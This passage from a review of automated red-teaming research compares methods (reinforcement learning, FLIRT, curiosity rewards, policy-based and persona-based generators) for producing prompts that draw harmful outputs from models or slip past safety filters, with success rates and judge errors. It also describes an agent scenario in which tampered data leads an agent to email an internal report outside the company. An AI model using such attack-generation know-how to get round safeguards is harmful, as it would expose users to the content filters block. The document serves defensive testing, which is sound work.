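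| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| People (BAD dataset) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Few-shot prompting doubled the success rate and reduced diversity only slightly. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The generator wrote mostly questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because the chatbot answered them badly.

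Rewarding average success favours repeating the most successful question. If three questions succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, a generator that uses them equally succeeds 50% of the time, and one that uses only the first succeeds 60% of the time. No mixture can succeed more often than its best question, so only the penalty gives the generator an incentive to write others.

A smaller generator, with 7 billion parameters, did not show the same trade-off. As Perez and colleagues lowered the few-shot temperature from 1 to 0.001, the share of offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed near 33. Instead, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. This does not matter to a tester if the chatbot has no filter, but an input filter would probably block many of those questions before they reached the chatbot.

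### The comparison with people

The human questions in the table come from BAD (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue), a dataset of conversations in which paid participants tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Perez and colleagues gave their chatbot the 2,598 questions that open the BAD conversations. Questions generated by reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 drew offensive replies about as often as the human questions and were about as repetitive.

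The two sets differed more in style. People wrote openly offensive questions far more often than any method in the table, and only about a quarter of the offensive replies they got followed a harmless question. An input filter would therefore probably have stopped more of the human attacks than of the generated ones.

The comparison somewhat favours the generators, because the people had been talking to other chatbots, whereas the few-shot, supervised and reinforcement-learning generators had all learned from this chatbot's failures. Perez and colleagues also report that 37 of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies never appear in BAD. This is some evidence that generators find different failures, but half a million questions would probably turn up phrases missing from a smaller dataset in any case.

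### Other harms, and the limits of the judge

Perez and colleagues had the generator target other harms by changing the heading of the list. They collected 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. Some were real numbers from the training data, including helplines that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. They also searched the replies to the original half million questions for leaked training text and found 1,709 that reproduced at least 13 consecutive words. Simple text matching was enough to judge the replies in both tests, so neither needed a classifier.

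Two further tests used human-written attacks as seed examples. To test for bias, the researchers replaced the group named in 20 offensive BAD questions with a blank, generated 100,000 similar questions, and filled the blanks with the names of different groups. The share of offensive replies varied greatly with the group. To test conversations, they gave the generator two BAD dialogues at a time as examples and ran it against the chatbot for up to 16 turns. The chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on, so a test that stops after one message would miss some failures.

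The main experiment can detect only the offensive replies that its judge flags. If the chatbot's output filter used the same judge and threshold, it would block all 18,444 of the flagged replies, but any offensive replies the judge missed would still reach users.

Judges also pick up accidental patterns. In BAD a person always speaks first, and people wrote most of the offensive messages, so the judge had learned to give first messages higher offensiveness scores. Perez and colleagues noticed this when the judge rated the generated questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. They put "Hello" in front of each question, which made the question the second message, and the rate for questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

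### Replacing the examples during the run

The few-shot method draws its examples from a fixed pool, so if almost nothing in the pool has succeeded, changing the sampling temperature won't help much. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) instead updates the examples after each result. The paper mainly tests Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model.

FLIRT starts with an instruction and four example prompts written by people. A small language model, GPT-Neo, writes a new prompt, and the image model generates an image from it. Two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, then check the image. If either one labels it unsafe, the new prompt becomes a candidate to replace one of the examples. Each run repeats this process 1,000 times.

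Mehrabi and colleagues compare four ways of using a new prompt that has succeeded. Suppose the four current examples are A, B, C and D, and the new prompt is E. "First in, first out" drops A and adds E, so after four successes none of the human-written examples remain and the prompts may drift from their original purpose. "Last in, first out" replaces D with E, and the next success replaces E. Since A, B and C stay, the prompts keep to their purpose, but the generator can learn from only one success at a time.

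"Scoring" replaces the lowest-scoring example with E if E scores higher. The score can be the judge's probability that the image is unsafe, or a weighted sum that also rewards diversity or mild wording. The fourth strategy, "scoring-LIFO", replaces D only if E improves the score, but forces a replacement if several rounds pass without one.

The targets included ordinary Stable Diffusion and four settings of Safe Stable Diffusion, a version with protections built into the image generation itself. The separate safety filter was off in the main experiment. The table gives success rates averaged over three sets of starting examples and, in brackets, the share of prompts that were not exact repeats.

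| Target, filter off | Few-shot from a fixed pool | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.6% (97.8%) | 85.2% (57.1%) | 69.7% (97.3%) |
| Safe, weak | 34.4% (97.3%) | 79.4% (71.6%) | 68.2% (97.1%) |
| Safe, medium | 23.9% (98.7%) | 90.8% (30.8%) | 56.3% (95.1%) |
| Safe, strong | 18.6% (99.1%) | 84.6% (38.1%) | 41.8% (91.9%) |
| Safe, maximum | 14.1% (98.0%) | 41.0% (88.8%) | 34.6% (96.8%) |

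Of the three methods in the table, scoring had the highest success rate on every target but also produced the most repeated prompts. "First in, first out", which is not in the table, had a higher success rate than scoring on the maximum setting, at 46.7%, but fewer than half of its prompts there were unique. Scoring-LIFO beat the fixed pool on every target with nearly as few repeats, which is the more useful result for someone looking for many weaknesses. However, the fixed pool held only 1,000 prompts here, compared with 500,000 in the original experiment. The comparison shows that FLIRT makes better use of a small number of attempts, but a larger pool might have closed part of the gap.

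### FLIRT with a filter in the target

Mehrabi and colleagues then repeated the test with Stable Diffusion's filter switched on. This filter converts each finished image to an embedding, compares it with a list of unsafe topics, and blocks the image if the match is too close. They used only one set of starting examples for this test, so the proper comparison is with that set's results with the filter off.

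| Target, scoring strategy | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 86.3% |
| Safe, weak | 84.7% | 79.6% |
| Safe, medium | 82.0% | 57.3% |
| Safe, strong | 86.8% | 55.0% |
| Safe, maximum | 36.2% | 23.4% |

The filter lowered the success rate on every target, but most of the attacks still worked. This design suits filter testing better than the Gopher experiment because the filter is part of the target and separate classifiers decide whether the image is unsafe. A success should therefore mean that the filter let through an image it ought to have blocked. The results don't give the filter's recall, though, because Mehrabi and colleagues report only successes against the whole system, not the number of unsafe images the filter stopped.

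The success rates can also hide repetition. With the filter on, "first in, first out" succeeded 80.9% of the time against the weak setting, but only 5.8% of its prompts were unique, or about 58 in a run of 1,000. Even those may be close paraphrases, since prompts that differ by a single word count as different.

In another experiment, Mehrabi and colleagues added a term to the score that favours prompts with low toxicity ratings from Perspective. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, the share of prompts that Perspective labelled toxic fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, but 53.6% of prompts still produced unsafe images, down from 93.2%. This suggests that a filter that checks only for toxic wording would miss many such prompts. The experiment didn't test this directly, because Perspective was used to score the prompts and wasn't part of the target.

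"FLIRT: Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming" also tests the method on GPT-Neo, a text model, without a filter. A classifier trained on ToxiGen judged whether the responses were toxic. Scoring-LIFO drew toxic responses 52.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the fixed pool.

### Paying the generator for novelty

FLIRT can include diversity in its score, but it measures diversity only among the few examples currently in the prompt, so a generator could return to an old idea once the earlier version is no longer among them. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) compare each new prompt with everything the generator has written during training.

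Their generator was GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, which they trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the average of

R(y) − β · KL − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ_S · B_S(x) + λ_C · B_C(x)

R(y) is the judge's score for the target's response y. KL is a penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2, which helps keep the prompts readable. The third term rewards randomness by giving a higher reward to less probable prompts, where π(x|z) is the generator's probability of writing prompt x after instruction z. The novelty rewards, B_S and B_C, are each the negative of the new prompt's similarity to earlier ones, with B_S comparing word sequences and B_C comparing embeddings.

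Hong and colleagues gave both novelty rewards a weight of 1, the same as the judge's score. If both similarity measures run from 0 to 1 and the other two terms are ignored, a familiar prompt whose response scores 0.9, with a similarity of 0.8 on both measures, gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.7. A new prompt whose response scores only 0.7, with a similarity of 0.2 on both, gets 0.3. The familiar prompt's reward was higher when the prompt was new, and it falls with each repetition.

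When Hong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature instead of adding novelty rewards, diversity increased but remained far below that of their method, since a generator can write at random and still return to the same ideas.

The benefit of the novelty rewards was clearest in a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, with 120,000 prompts per method. Four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts whose responses scored above 0.9. Adding the novelty rewards raised this to about 50,000. Two of the ordinary runs had settled on a few prompts that worked, while the other two produced varied prompts that mostly failed. On some easier targets, the novelty rewards also increased the success rate, probably because a generator that keeps exploring is more likely to find prompts that work.

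Hong and colleagues do not describe a filter around any of their targets. They considered output filters usually infeasible because a system might have to generate several answers before one passed. A product can avoid this problem by showing a stock refusal instead of the blocked answer, so their results apply only to the models behind such products.

### The reply about cats

One of their targets was Llama 2, a Meta chatbot with extensive safety training. Meta had reported no toxic responses in a test that used ToxiGen's prompts and classifier. Using the same classifier, Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew responses it labeled toxic.

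The published examples are surprising. In one, the generator asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, and Llama 2 answers that cats can't be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The judge gave this reply a toxicity score of 0.9871. A reply that dogs and cats can't live in the same house scored 0.9125, and one that college football is not a real activity scored 0.51.

These replies are silly but not toxic, so the generator had found an error in the classifier. Llama 2's instructions were to explain when a question made no sense. It did this for sensible questions too, which produced many sentences of the form "X is not capable of Y". ToxiGen consists of statements about groups of people, and the hateful ones often deny that a group has ordinary feelings or abilities. The classifier probably learned to react to such denials, whatever their subject. Of the 14 different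 examples in the paper, the closest to a real insult is a reply claiming that a Chinese cook has no personal life.

The judge's false positives matter more when the target rarely gives toxic replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic reply to one prompt in 10,000, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. About ten out of eleven recorded successes would then be mistakes, even if the prompts were random. A generator that learns from the judge will increase that share if the mistakes are easier to reproduce than the real failures. The 196 prompts therefore can't be counted as 196 toxic replies, and based on the published examples, the true number could be much smaller.

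Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke Llama 2 for five minutes each. None of their 100 attempts drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers present this as evidence for the strength of automated red teaming. A simpler explanation is that the participants were trying to elicit insults, which Llama 2 refused to produce, and had no reason to try topics such as friendship with cats.

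Hong and colleagues also targeted Dolly, using a different hate-speech classifier as the judge, and compared the judge's labels with GPT-4's. According to their table of agreements, GPT-4 labeled about 47% of the judge's "toxic" responses not toxic, even though its instructions defined toxicity very broadly. The paper separately gives a precision of 0.71, which would put the disagreement at 29%. The two figures are inconsistent, but either is large enough to change a success rate substantially. Two other toxicity classifiers agreed closely with the judge, but this offers limited reassurance because similar classifiers can make the same mistakes.

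Mehrabi and colleagues had also tested the effect of judge errors by randomly flipping up to 20% of their classifiers' labels. Scoring remained the most successful strategy, with a success rate of 77.6% at the highest noise level. But the test shows only that FLIRT can tolerate random errors. It doesn't show that FLIRT can tolerate consistent ones, such as the error about cats, which follow a pattern that a generator could learn.

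However, the cat reply would have been useful to someone testing the ToxiGen classifier as a filter, because it is a clear false positive that the generator found without being instructed to look for one. A run that tests a chatbot poorly can still be a good test of the classifier that scores its replies, as long as a person reads the results.

### Learning which combinations to try

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), researchers trained a small separate network to choose pairs of harmful requests and tactics from WildTeaming's material, rather than training the generator. The 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics give about 672 million possible pairs, so a run of 10,000 attempts can try only a tiny fraction of them.

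Before each attempt, the system draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic. The network, which has only 2,201 weights, uses short embeddings of both texts to predict how well each pair will do. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so one success also raises the predictions for related pairs. The generator, Mixtral, turns the chosen pair into a prompt, the target responds, the judge evaluates the response, and the network updates its weights. The system never reuses a successful pair.

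The network chooses pairs by Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each pair from a bell curve around its prediction and picks the pair with the highest score. Always choosing the pair with the highest prediction could leave pairs with uncertain predictions untested. With Thompson sampling, a pair with a prediction of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 will beat one with a prediction of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 about one time in six. Testing the less certain pair reduces the uncertainty whether it succeeds or fails, and after a failure the system chooses it less often.

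A setting called λ controls how wide the curves are. The researchers compared a "subtle" version, which explores more, with an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. These are the results for Llama 3 70B over 10,000 attempts:

| | Random pairs (WildTeaming) | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
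| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful prompts | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice, but the 3,624 extra successes added only 188 requests to the total, because most were new ways to ask for the same things. The subtle version had far fewer successes but covered more requests than either alternative, and its prompts were hardly more alike than the random ones. The same pattern held on the other two targets, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B.

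Networks trained on one target also worked on another, though sometimes much less well. An aggressive network trained on Mistral 7B succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random pairs and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama 3 70B itself. A network trained on Llama 3 70B did almost as well on Mistral 7B as one trained there, at 55.5% against 56.7%. An operator who can't send thousands of test prompts to a live product might therefore train on a substitute and accept a lower success rate.

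None of the three targets had a filter. Llama Guard 2, a guard model, judged the targets' answers, so the results don't show which unsafe answers it would miss as a filter.

The study also reports success rates of 100% for Mistral 7B and 93.4% for Llama 3 70B on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that invents its own tactics, had reached 97.6% and 67.2%. A different classifier judged these answers, which makes it less likely that the system was only exploiting errors in Llama Guard 2. But a request counted as a success if any of up to 150 attempts worked, so these figures aren't comparable with the per-attempt success rates given above.

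### Success rate and diversity

Within each method, the setting that increases success usually reduces diversity. Weakening the penalty had this effect for Gopher, as did lowering the weight on diversity for FLIRT. The trade-off can also appear unintentionally. When the aggressive version in the 2026 study used three tactics per prompt instead of one, successes against Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5,579 to 3,711, while the number of different requests among them rose from 1,900 to 2,725.

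A tester adjusting one tool has to trade success rate against variety, but this isn't a fixed limit on automated testing, because a better search can improve both. The subtle version succeeded more often than random choice without making the prompts noticeably more alike, and novelty rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning.

Whether to favour success rate or diversity depends on what the tester wants to learn. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so a high success rate is a reasonable sign of the risk from a determined attacker, even if it comes from a few similar prompts. An operator repairing a filter gains more from diversity, because one fix may block every question about being invisible. But diversity is useful only among prompts that succeed. Two of the ordinary runs against GPT-3.5 produced very varied prompts, almost none of which worked.

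The studies also measure diversity differently. FLIRT's main measure counts exact repeats, Self-BLEU compares wording, and embeddings compare meaning. The aggressive version in the 2026 study used the most varied tactics of the three but produced the most similar prompts. For testing a filter, the most useful measure would probably be the number of different reasons for its mistakes, which none of these measures captures directly. Fifty misspellings of one insult may all get past a filter for the same reason, and two prompts with nearly the same meaning can get past it for unrelated reasons.

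## Which harms suit generation from examples, and which do not

ToxiGen and the Gopher experiments dealt mostly with offensive language, which suits automated generation unusually well because hateful posts are easy to find and most people recognise them. A tester who applies the same method to false medical claims or instructions for a weapon may produce prompts that nobody on the team can label.

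### Conditions for good seeds

Real examples make good seeds if the harm is visible in the text, testers can find plenty of examples and lawfully keep them, and an ordinary reader or model can label what the generator writes. The book club's spoilers meet only some of these conditions. Members post plenty of spoilers, but "It was the gardener" looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the novel, so only someone who has can label the generated ones.

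The table applies the conditions to seven harms. The entries are judgements, and the details of a filter's policy can change them.

| Harm | Visible in the text? | Can testers collect examples? | Who can label the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Usually | Yes, from public forums | Most readers, though they disagree |
| Harassment | Often only across several messages | Yes, but they concern private people | Readers who see the whole exchange |
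| Self-harm | Encouragement is, hints less so | Some, often from people in distress | Most readers for encouragement, trained ones for hints |
| False claims | No | Yes | Someone who checks the facts |
| Private data | The format is, the source is not | Risky, but invented details work | A text search, if the details are invented |
| Dangerous technical instructions | The topic is, the accuracy is not | Requests yes, working instructions no | Experts |
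| Sexual content | Usually | Yes for adults, illegal for children in most countries | Most readers |

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reprints the policy behind Llama Guard, and the policy's definitions vary widely in how much outside knowledge they require. A reader can see whether a response contains erotica, which breaks the rule on sexual content. A response breaks the rule on defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation, and the rule on privacy only if the information is sensitive and not public. A reader can't establish any of these conditions from the response alone.

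Hate speech comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but labelling it can take specialist knowledge, since ToxiGen's crowd workers missed praise for a misogynistic movement. Harassment is harder because it depends on who is speaking and how often. For example, "I saw you at the station again" is frightening from a stranger who has sent it ten times, but not from a friend. A generator that copies single messages can't reproduce that context, so the seeds should be whole exchanges.

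For self-harm, testers need to distinguish a user's message from the model's reply. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives "I feel like my life is hopeless" as an example of a test that only implies a risk. The message breaks no sensible rule, and a filter that blocked it could cut off someone who needs help. But a reply that encouraged the person to give up would be harmful, so testers need examples of bad replies as well as worrying messages.

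The same distinction affects technical instructions. A request for instructions contains no instructions, so testers can safely keep thousands of requests to test an input filter. Testing an output filter requires answers, and a collection of working answers would itself be dangerous. The answers are also hard to label. Llama Guard's rule on indiscriminate weapons covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" making them. Most people can recognise encouragement, but it may take a chemist to tell whether a set of steps would enable someone to make a nerve agent. An operator can avoid the problem by blocking the whole topic, but the filter will then block chemistry students' questions too.

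Real private data is unsuitable for generation from examples, because privacy law often limits who may hold it and a reader can't tell whose phone number a message contains. Invented details, like the ones Deniz and colleagues inserted into legal and medical documents, solve both problems. Sexual writing about adults is plentiful and easy to recognise. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and in some the law also covers text, so ordinary testers can't collect seed examples for the category that operators most want to block.

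*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that red teaming adds little for harms that are easy to label, because if a program can already recognise the bad output, a developer can use it as a filter. This objection is weaker for testing filters than for testing models, because the labeller can be much slower than the filter. A person who spends a minute on each message can grade 2,000 test prompts in a working week but can't screen the traffic of a live product.

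### False claims

False claims are easy to collect, but neither the generator nor an ordinary reader can identify a new one from its wording. For example, a sentence that gives the wrong polling date looks just like one that gives the right date.

To build the CommonClaim dataset, Casper and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 for interesting facts, removed sentences that didn't resemble factual claims, and had two contractors label each of 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The combined labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two contractors agreed on only 60.5% of the statements. For 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false", and for the rest, one chose "neither".

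These labels record what people believe, which is easier to collect than the truth but sometimes differs from it. The contractors labelled it true that camels store water in their humps, which is a myth, and chose "neither" for the claim that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived. If a filter flagged the claim about camels, a tester using these labels would count it as a false positive.

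Casper and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels, and used reinforcement learning to train a generator whose prompts would make GPT-3 produce text that the classifiers labelled false. For comparison, they repeated this with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. The CREAK classifiers labelled 95% of the resulting text false, but the text was mostly toxic or described violent events, and was not particularly likely to be untrue. The generator had found a kind of writing that the classifiers mislabelled, much as the generator in the Llama 2 experiment did with its questions about cats.

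Labelling the same 20,000 statements with ChatGPT worked no better. It marked as false only about a quarter of the statements that people had marked false, and a generator trained against its labels also failed to draw out untrue statements. The experiment shows that not every fluent model can replace a fact-checker, although a newer model that can search for evidence would probably agree with people more often than this one from 2023.

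The CommonClaim classifiers gave better results. The share of GPT-3's text that they labelled false rose from 30% to 74%, and the generator's prompts converged on American politics, where false claims are common. Casper and colleagues present this as success in eliciting false text, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests, because the 74% comes from the same classifiers that rewarded the generator. In validation, those classifiers recognised only 44% of the false statements. If they did equally well on the original 20,000 statements, only about a third of their "false" labels matched people's labels. Many of the published outputs are also broken sentences about parties and candidates, and make no checkable claim.

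A tester can avoid part of this by starting from claims that fact-checkers have already refuted, so that each seed comes with its evidence. The generator can still turn a false claim into a true one by altering a date or adding "some people believe", so someone has to check each new version against the evidence for the seed.

### Harmless prompts that produce harmful pictures

Image generators create a different problem, because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture. In *ART*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this on three versions of Stable Diffusion. They searched a public gallery, where people share their prompts and the resulting images, for 81 keywords in seven categories of harm. They kept the results in which none of three text classifiers flagged the prompt but at least one of three image classifiers flagged the image. This left about 15,600 pairs of an apparently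 safe prompt and an unsafe image.

The pairs matter because a generator could not learn from the prompts alone what had gone wrong. Li and colleagues used the pairs to train two models. One takes an image and its prompt and generates suggestions for bringing the next image closer to a category such as violence, and the other rewrites the prompt. A rewritten prompt counted as a success if four text classifiers passed it and any of six image classifiers flagged at least one of five images made from it. The success rates were 56.25%, 57.87% and 63.31% on the three versions.

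That rule is generous, since each prompt gets five images and six classifiers check each image. Ordinary photo captions succeeded 6.27% of the time on the oldest version, which roughly indicates how often the classifiers react to everyday pictures. Some of the "safe" prompts also seem likely to disturb. One prompt in the gallery opposes violence against women and is clearly harmless, but the writer of another, which asks for a "scary russian sleep experiment", presumably expected something unpleasant.

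Li and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's safety filter while generating images for these tests, but used it as one of the six judges. On images from the violence prompts, it raised 24 flags, while Q16, which FLIRT had also used as a judge, raised 400. On images from the sexual prompts, the counts were much closer, at 78 for the filter and 99 for Q16. The filter may miss most violent images, or Q16 may flag too many. Only people looking at the images could settle which, and they would disagree as well. Li and colleagues note that mostly North Americans labelled Q16's training data, while three authors from Asia labelled the data for two of the other judges, and that the classifiers sometimes give different results.

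### Harm done by actions

Text alone gives even less information when an agent acts for its user. In an example from *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to email the week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent reads the file, looks up the contact, exports the report and sends it. Each step is permitted, but someone has tampered with the information the agent relies on, and an internal report leaves the company.

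Harm done through tools falls outside informational harm as defined here, but it shows the limit of copying past cases. Jung and colleagues' simulated environment has 30 services with 914 tools, such as "share this document" or "send this payment". These tools can be combined in far more ways than any collection of incidents could record, and a newly connected service has no past incidents to copy.

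X-AgentRed therefore builds its tests from descriptions of the tools. A language model lists what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes, and what harm that change could do. The system links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs. For example, creating a document allows an agent to share it. The system then picks a tool that could cause a chosen harm, works backwards through the links to find a sequence of tools that leads to it, and writes an innocent user request and a starting situation to match. After running the test, it tries other tools in sequences that caused harm and repairs sequences that got stuck.

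Across four recent models, 19.2% of X-AgentRed's scenarios ended in harm, compared with 10.5% and 2.7% for two methods in which a language model proposes the steps itself. X-AgentRed also used 41.5% of the available tools, against 13.9% and 23.7%. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judge models both found harm, based on the actions and the resulting state of the services. Accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the rate by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the target. X-AgentRed's lead is probably real, since the same rule applied to all three methods, but each configuration ran only once, in a simulation run by a language model. The rates are weak evidence of how often real agents cause harm.

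### Starting from a policy

Testers can also start from a written description of what the filter should block, without any examples. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), short for AI-assisted red teaming, uses a structured list of topics. It demonstrates the method on a hypothetical writing tool for users around the world, whose developers want to prevent help with dangerous or illegal activities. A language model first lists such activities, then lists kinds of writing and regions of the world. The developers can edit the lists and choose how many prompts to request for each entry. The model then writes prompts that combine an activity, a kind of writing and a region, and records the combination so the developers know what each prompt was meant to test.

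A generator can add a lot of local detail this way. Its prompts about vandalism named Michelangelo's *David* in Florence and a mural of Queen Liliʻuokalani in Honolulu. Radharapu and colleagues judged 92.5% of a sample of 120 prompts good enough for adversarial testing.

They also counted keywords from the lists in their 3,269 prompts and in five other sets. Four were public sets that other researchers had built for different purposes. They generated the fifth for the same writing tool, using a method adapted from Perez and colleagues. Place names appeared at a rate of 0.41 per prompt in AART's set, compared with at most 0.03 in the others. Dangerous activities appeared at 0.38, compared with 0.21 in the adapted set and at most 0.10 in the public ones. The gap with the public sets mainly confirms that AART's prompts follow their instructions, but it also suggests that an old test set may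 barely cover the risks of a new product. The adapted set is a fairer comparison, and AART's lead over it was smaller for dangerous activities.

The prompts were still badly balanced. Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia supplied more than half of the place names, and cockfighting was among the five most common activities, though few operators would rank it among their main worries. A list of topics ensures that each one appears, but it doesn't show how often people ask for them.

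### Measuring what a policy-based generator covers

*Jailbreak-Zero* uses even less material. The generator, Google's Gemma 3, receives one of Llama Guard's 14 policies and writes thousands of prompts that might lead a model to violate that policy. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times, and Llama Guard 3 classifies the answers. A prompt counts as a success only if all five answers are unsafe, which is stricter than ART's rule of one unsafe answer in five.

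Hu and colleagues score the result on three measures besides the success rate. *Coverage* is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed, after they remove near-duplicates. *Diversity* is the average number of topic clusters among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. *Fidelity* compares the generated prompts with real ones by perplexity, a measure of how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on prompts that people had sent to chatbots and calculated

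Fidelity = (1/P) · Σ (PPL_D / PPL_p)

where P is the number of policies, PPL_D is the model's perplexity on the real prompts, and PPL_p is its perplexity on the prompts generated for policy p. If the real prompts have a perplexity of 30 and the generated ones 60, fidelity is 0.5. A higher score means that the generated prompts read more like real ones.

| Generator | Coverage | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
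|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text only | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Policy text, steered towards new topics and realistic wording | 50.0% | 15.2% | 216 | 0.480 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successful prompts | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on varied and realistic successful prompts | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The steered version shows the generator a prompt that has already worked and asks for one on a different topic. It also mixes the generator's word probabilities with those of a small model trained on real prompts. Both techniques did what Hu and colleagues intended, but they reduced coverage and the success rate. Training on varied and realistic successes improved on the policy-only version in all four columns, but the generator then depended on thousands of earlier successes as well as the policy.

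Coverage loses detail because it records each policy only as covered or not covered. A success rate of 9% counts as not covered, and 11% counts as covered. The policy-only version covered nine of the 14 policies, and the five it missed included privacy, sexual content and elections. The elections result is hard to interpret because Llama 3.1 may rarely give wrong information about voting, the generator's prompts may have failed to elicit it, or Llama Guard 3 may have failed to detect it, since it classifies text without checking facts. A generator can use a policy to target a harm that has no seed examples, but the tester still needs a way to label the result.

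Hu and colleagues also report success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5, two models from 2024. A harmful request counted as a success if any of 30 prompts worked, and the researchers had chosen those 30 as the best of 1,000 they tried on smaller models. They left out newer commercial models partly because extra layers of moderation, which are what someone testing a filter wants to study, might confuse the results.

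### Speakers instead of seeds

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a short persona, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, instead of a seed prompt, and asked it to write harmful requests from that person's point of view. The personas came from a general collection that language models had derived from web text, whereas the speakers in PersonaHate came from real hateful posts. A second model predicted how many of six small chatbots each prompt would succeed against, and the generator rewrote the weak prompts.

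The 820 AutoRed prompts with the highest predicted score drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o 81.8% of the time and from Claude 3.5 43.5% of the time. The best of four methods that rewrite seed prompts reached 74.9% and 9.7%. The AutoRed prompts also differed more from one another in meaning. Four human-written sets succeeded less than 4% of the time on both models, but unlike the AutoRed prompts, theirs had not first been selected for success against six other chatbots.

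Labelling is again the weak point. When Diao and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the 820 prompts might lead to unsafe output, it flagged 70% of them, compared with at least 99% for the human-written sets. A DeepSeek model flagged only 8%. Diao and colleagues conclude that the prompts hide their danger behind professional language, which would make them good tests for an input filter. But the figures would look similar if some of the prompts were ordinary professional questions and Llama Guard 2, which classified the answers, had misclassified technical detail as harmful. Deciding whether a question about modifying a medical device is dangerous or ordinary requires someone who knows the device.

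### Policies against examples

In benchmarks such as HarmBench, every method tries to get a model to fulfil the same standard list of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues argue that a fixed list can't cover every risk, especially when policies change often, and that developers who train a model on the list may teach it to refuse those requests without making it safer in general. Few-shot prompting from real messages is less prone to this memorisation because it produces new prompts, but it still tends to miss any harm that the seed messages leave out.

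The worry about narrow fixes is justified, even when prompts are generated without seeds. Diao and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to refuse 2,000 AutoRed prompts. Its failure rate fell from 70.4% to 0.4% on a separate AutoRed set, but only from 44.6% to 19.4% on prompts from ReNeLLM, which rewrites seed requests. On prompts from CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code, the rate rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.7%. Testing only on AutoRed would have made the fix look nearly perfect. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues, two rounds of training against earlier prompts lowered the policy-only generator's success rate from 21.1% to 13.7%, about two thirds of its original level. A model trained on prompts from a single generator seems to learn partly about that generator's style.

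The main argument for using real examples is that they show wording a policy leaves out. A policy on hate speech names the protected characteristics but doesn't list the nicknames and half-jokes that people on a particular forum use, or the Singaporean slang that RabakBench draws on. AART's generator could name the monuments of Honolulu, but that is different from writing as the city's residents do, and its prompts were all in English. The perplexity scores in *Jailbreak-Zero* also support using real examples, since a fidelity of 0.475 means that the generated prompts were roughly twice as hard to predict as real ones. That comparison itself required real prompts, though they were an imperfect standard because they came from ordinary conversations, and real harmful requests may read differently from ordinary ones.

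Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They divided eight broad kinds of risk into 2,255 specific terms, searched for questions by human red-teamers that contained each term, and used those questions as examples. If they found none for a term, GPT-4 wrote one. The system chose less-used terms more often, which corrects the kind of imbalance found in AART. It produced about 128,000 questions. Llama 2's chat model scored above 96 out of 100 for safety on crime and unethical behaviour but below 80 on misinformation, professional advice, and environmental and social ethics. Seeds from hate forums would not have tested those last three areas. However, GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, and it may not assess medical or legal advice well.

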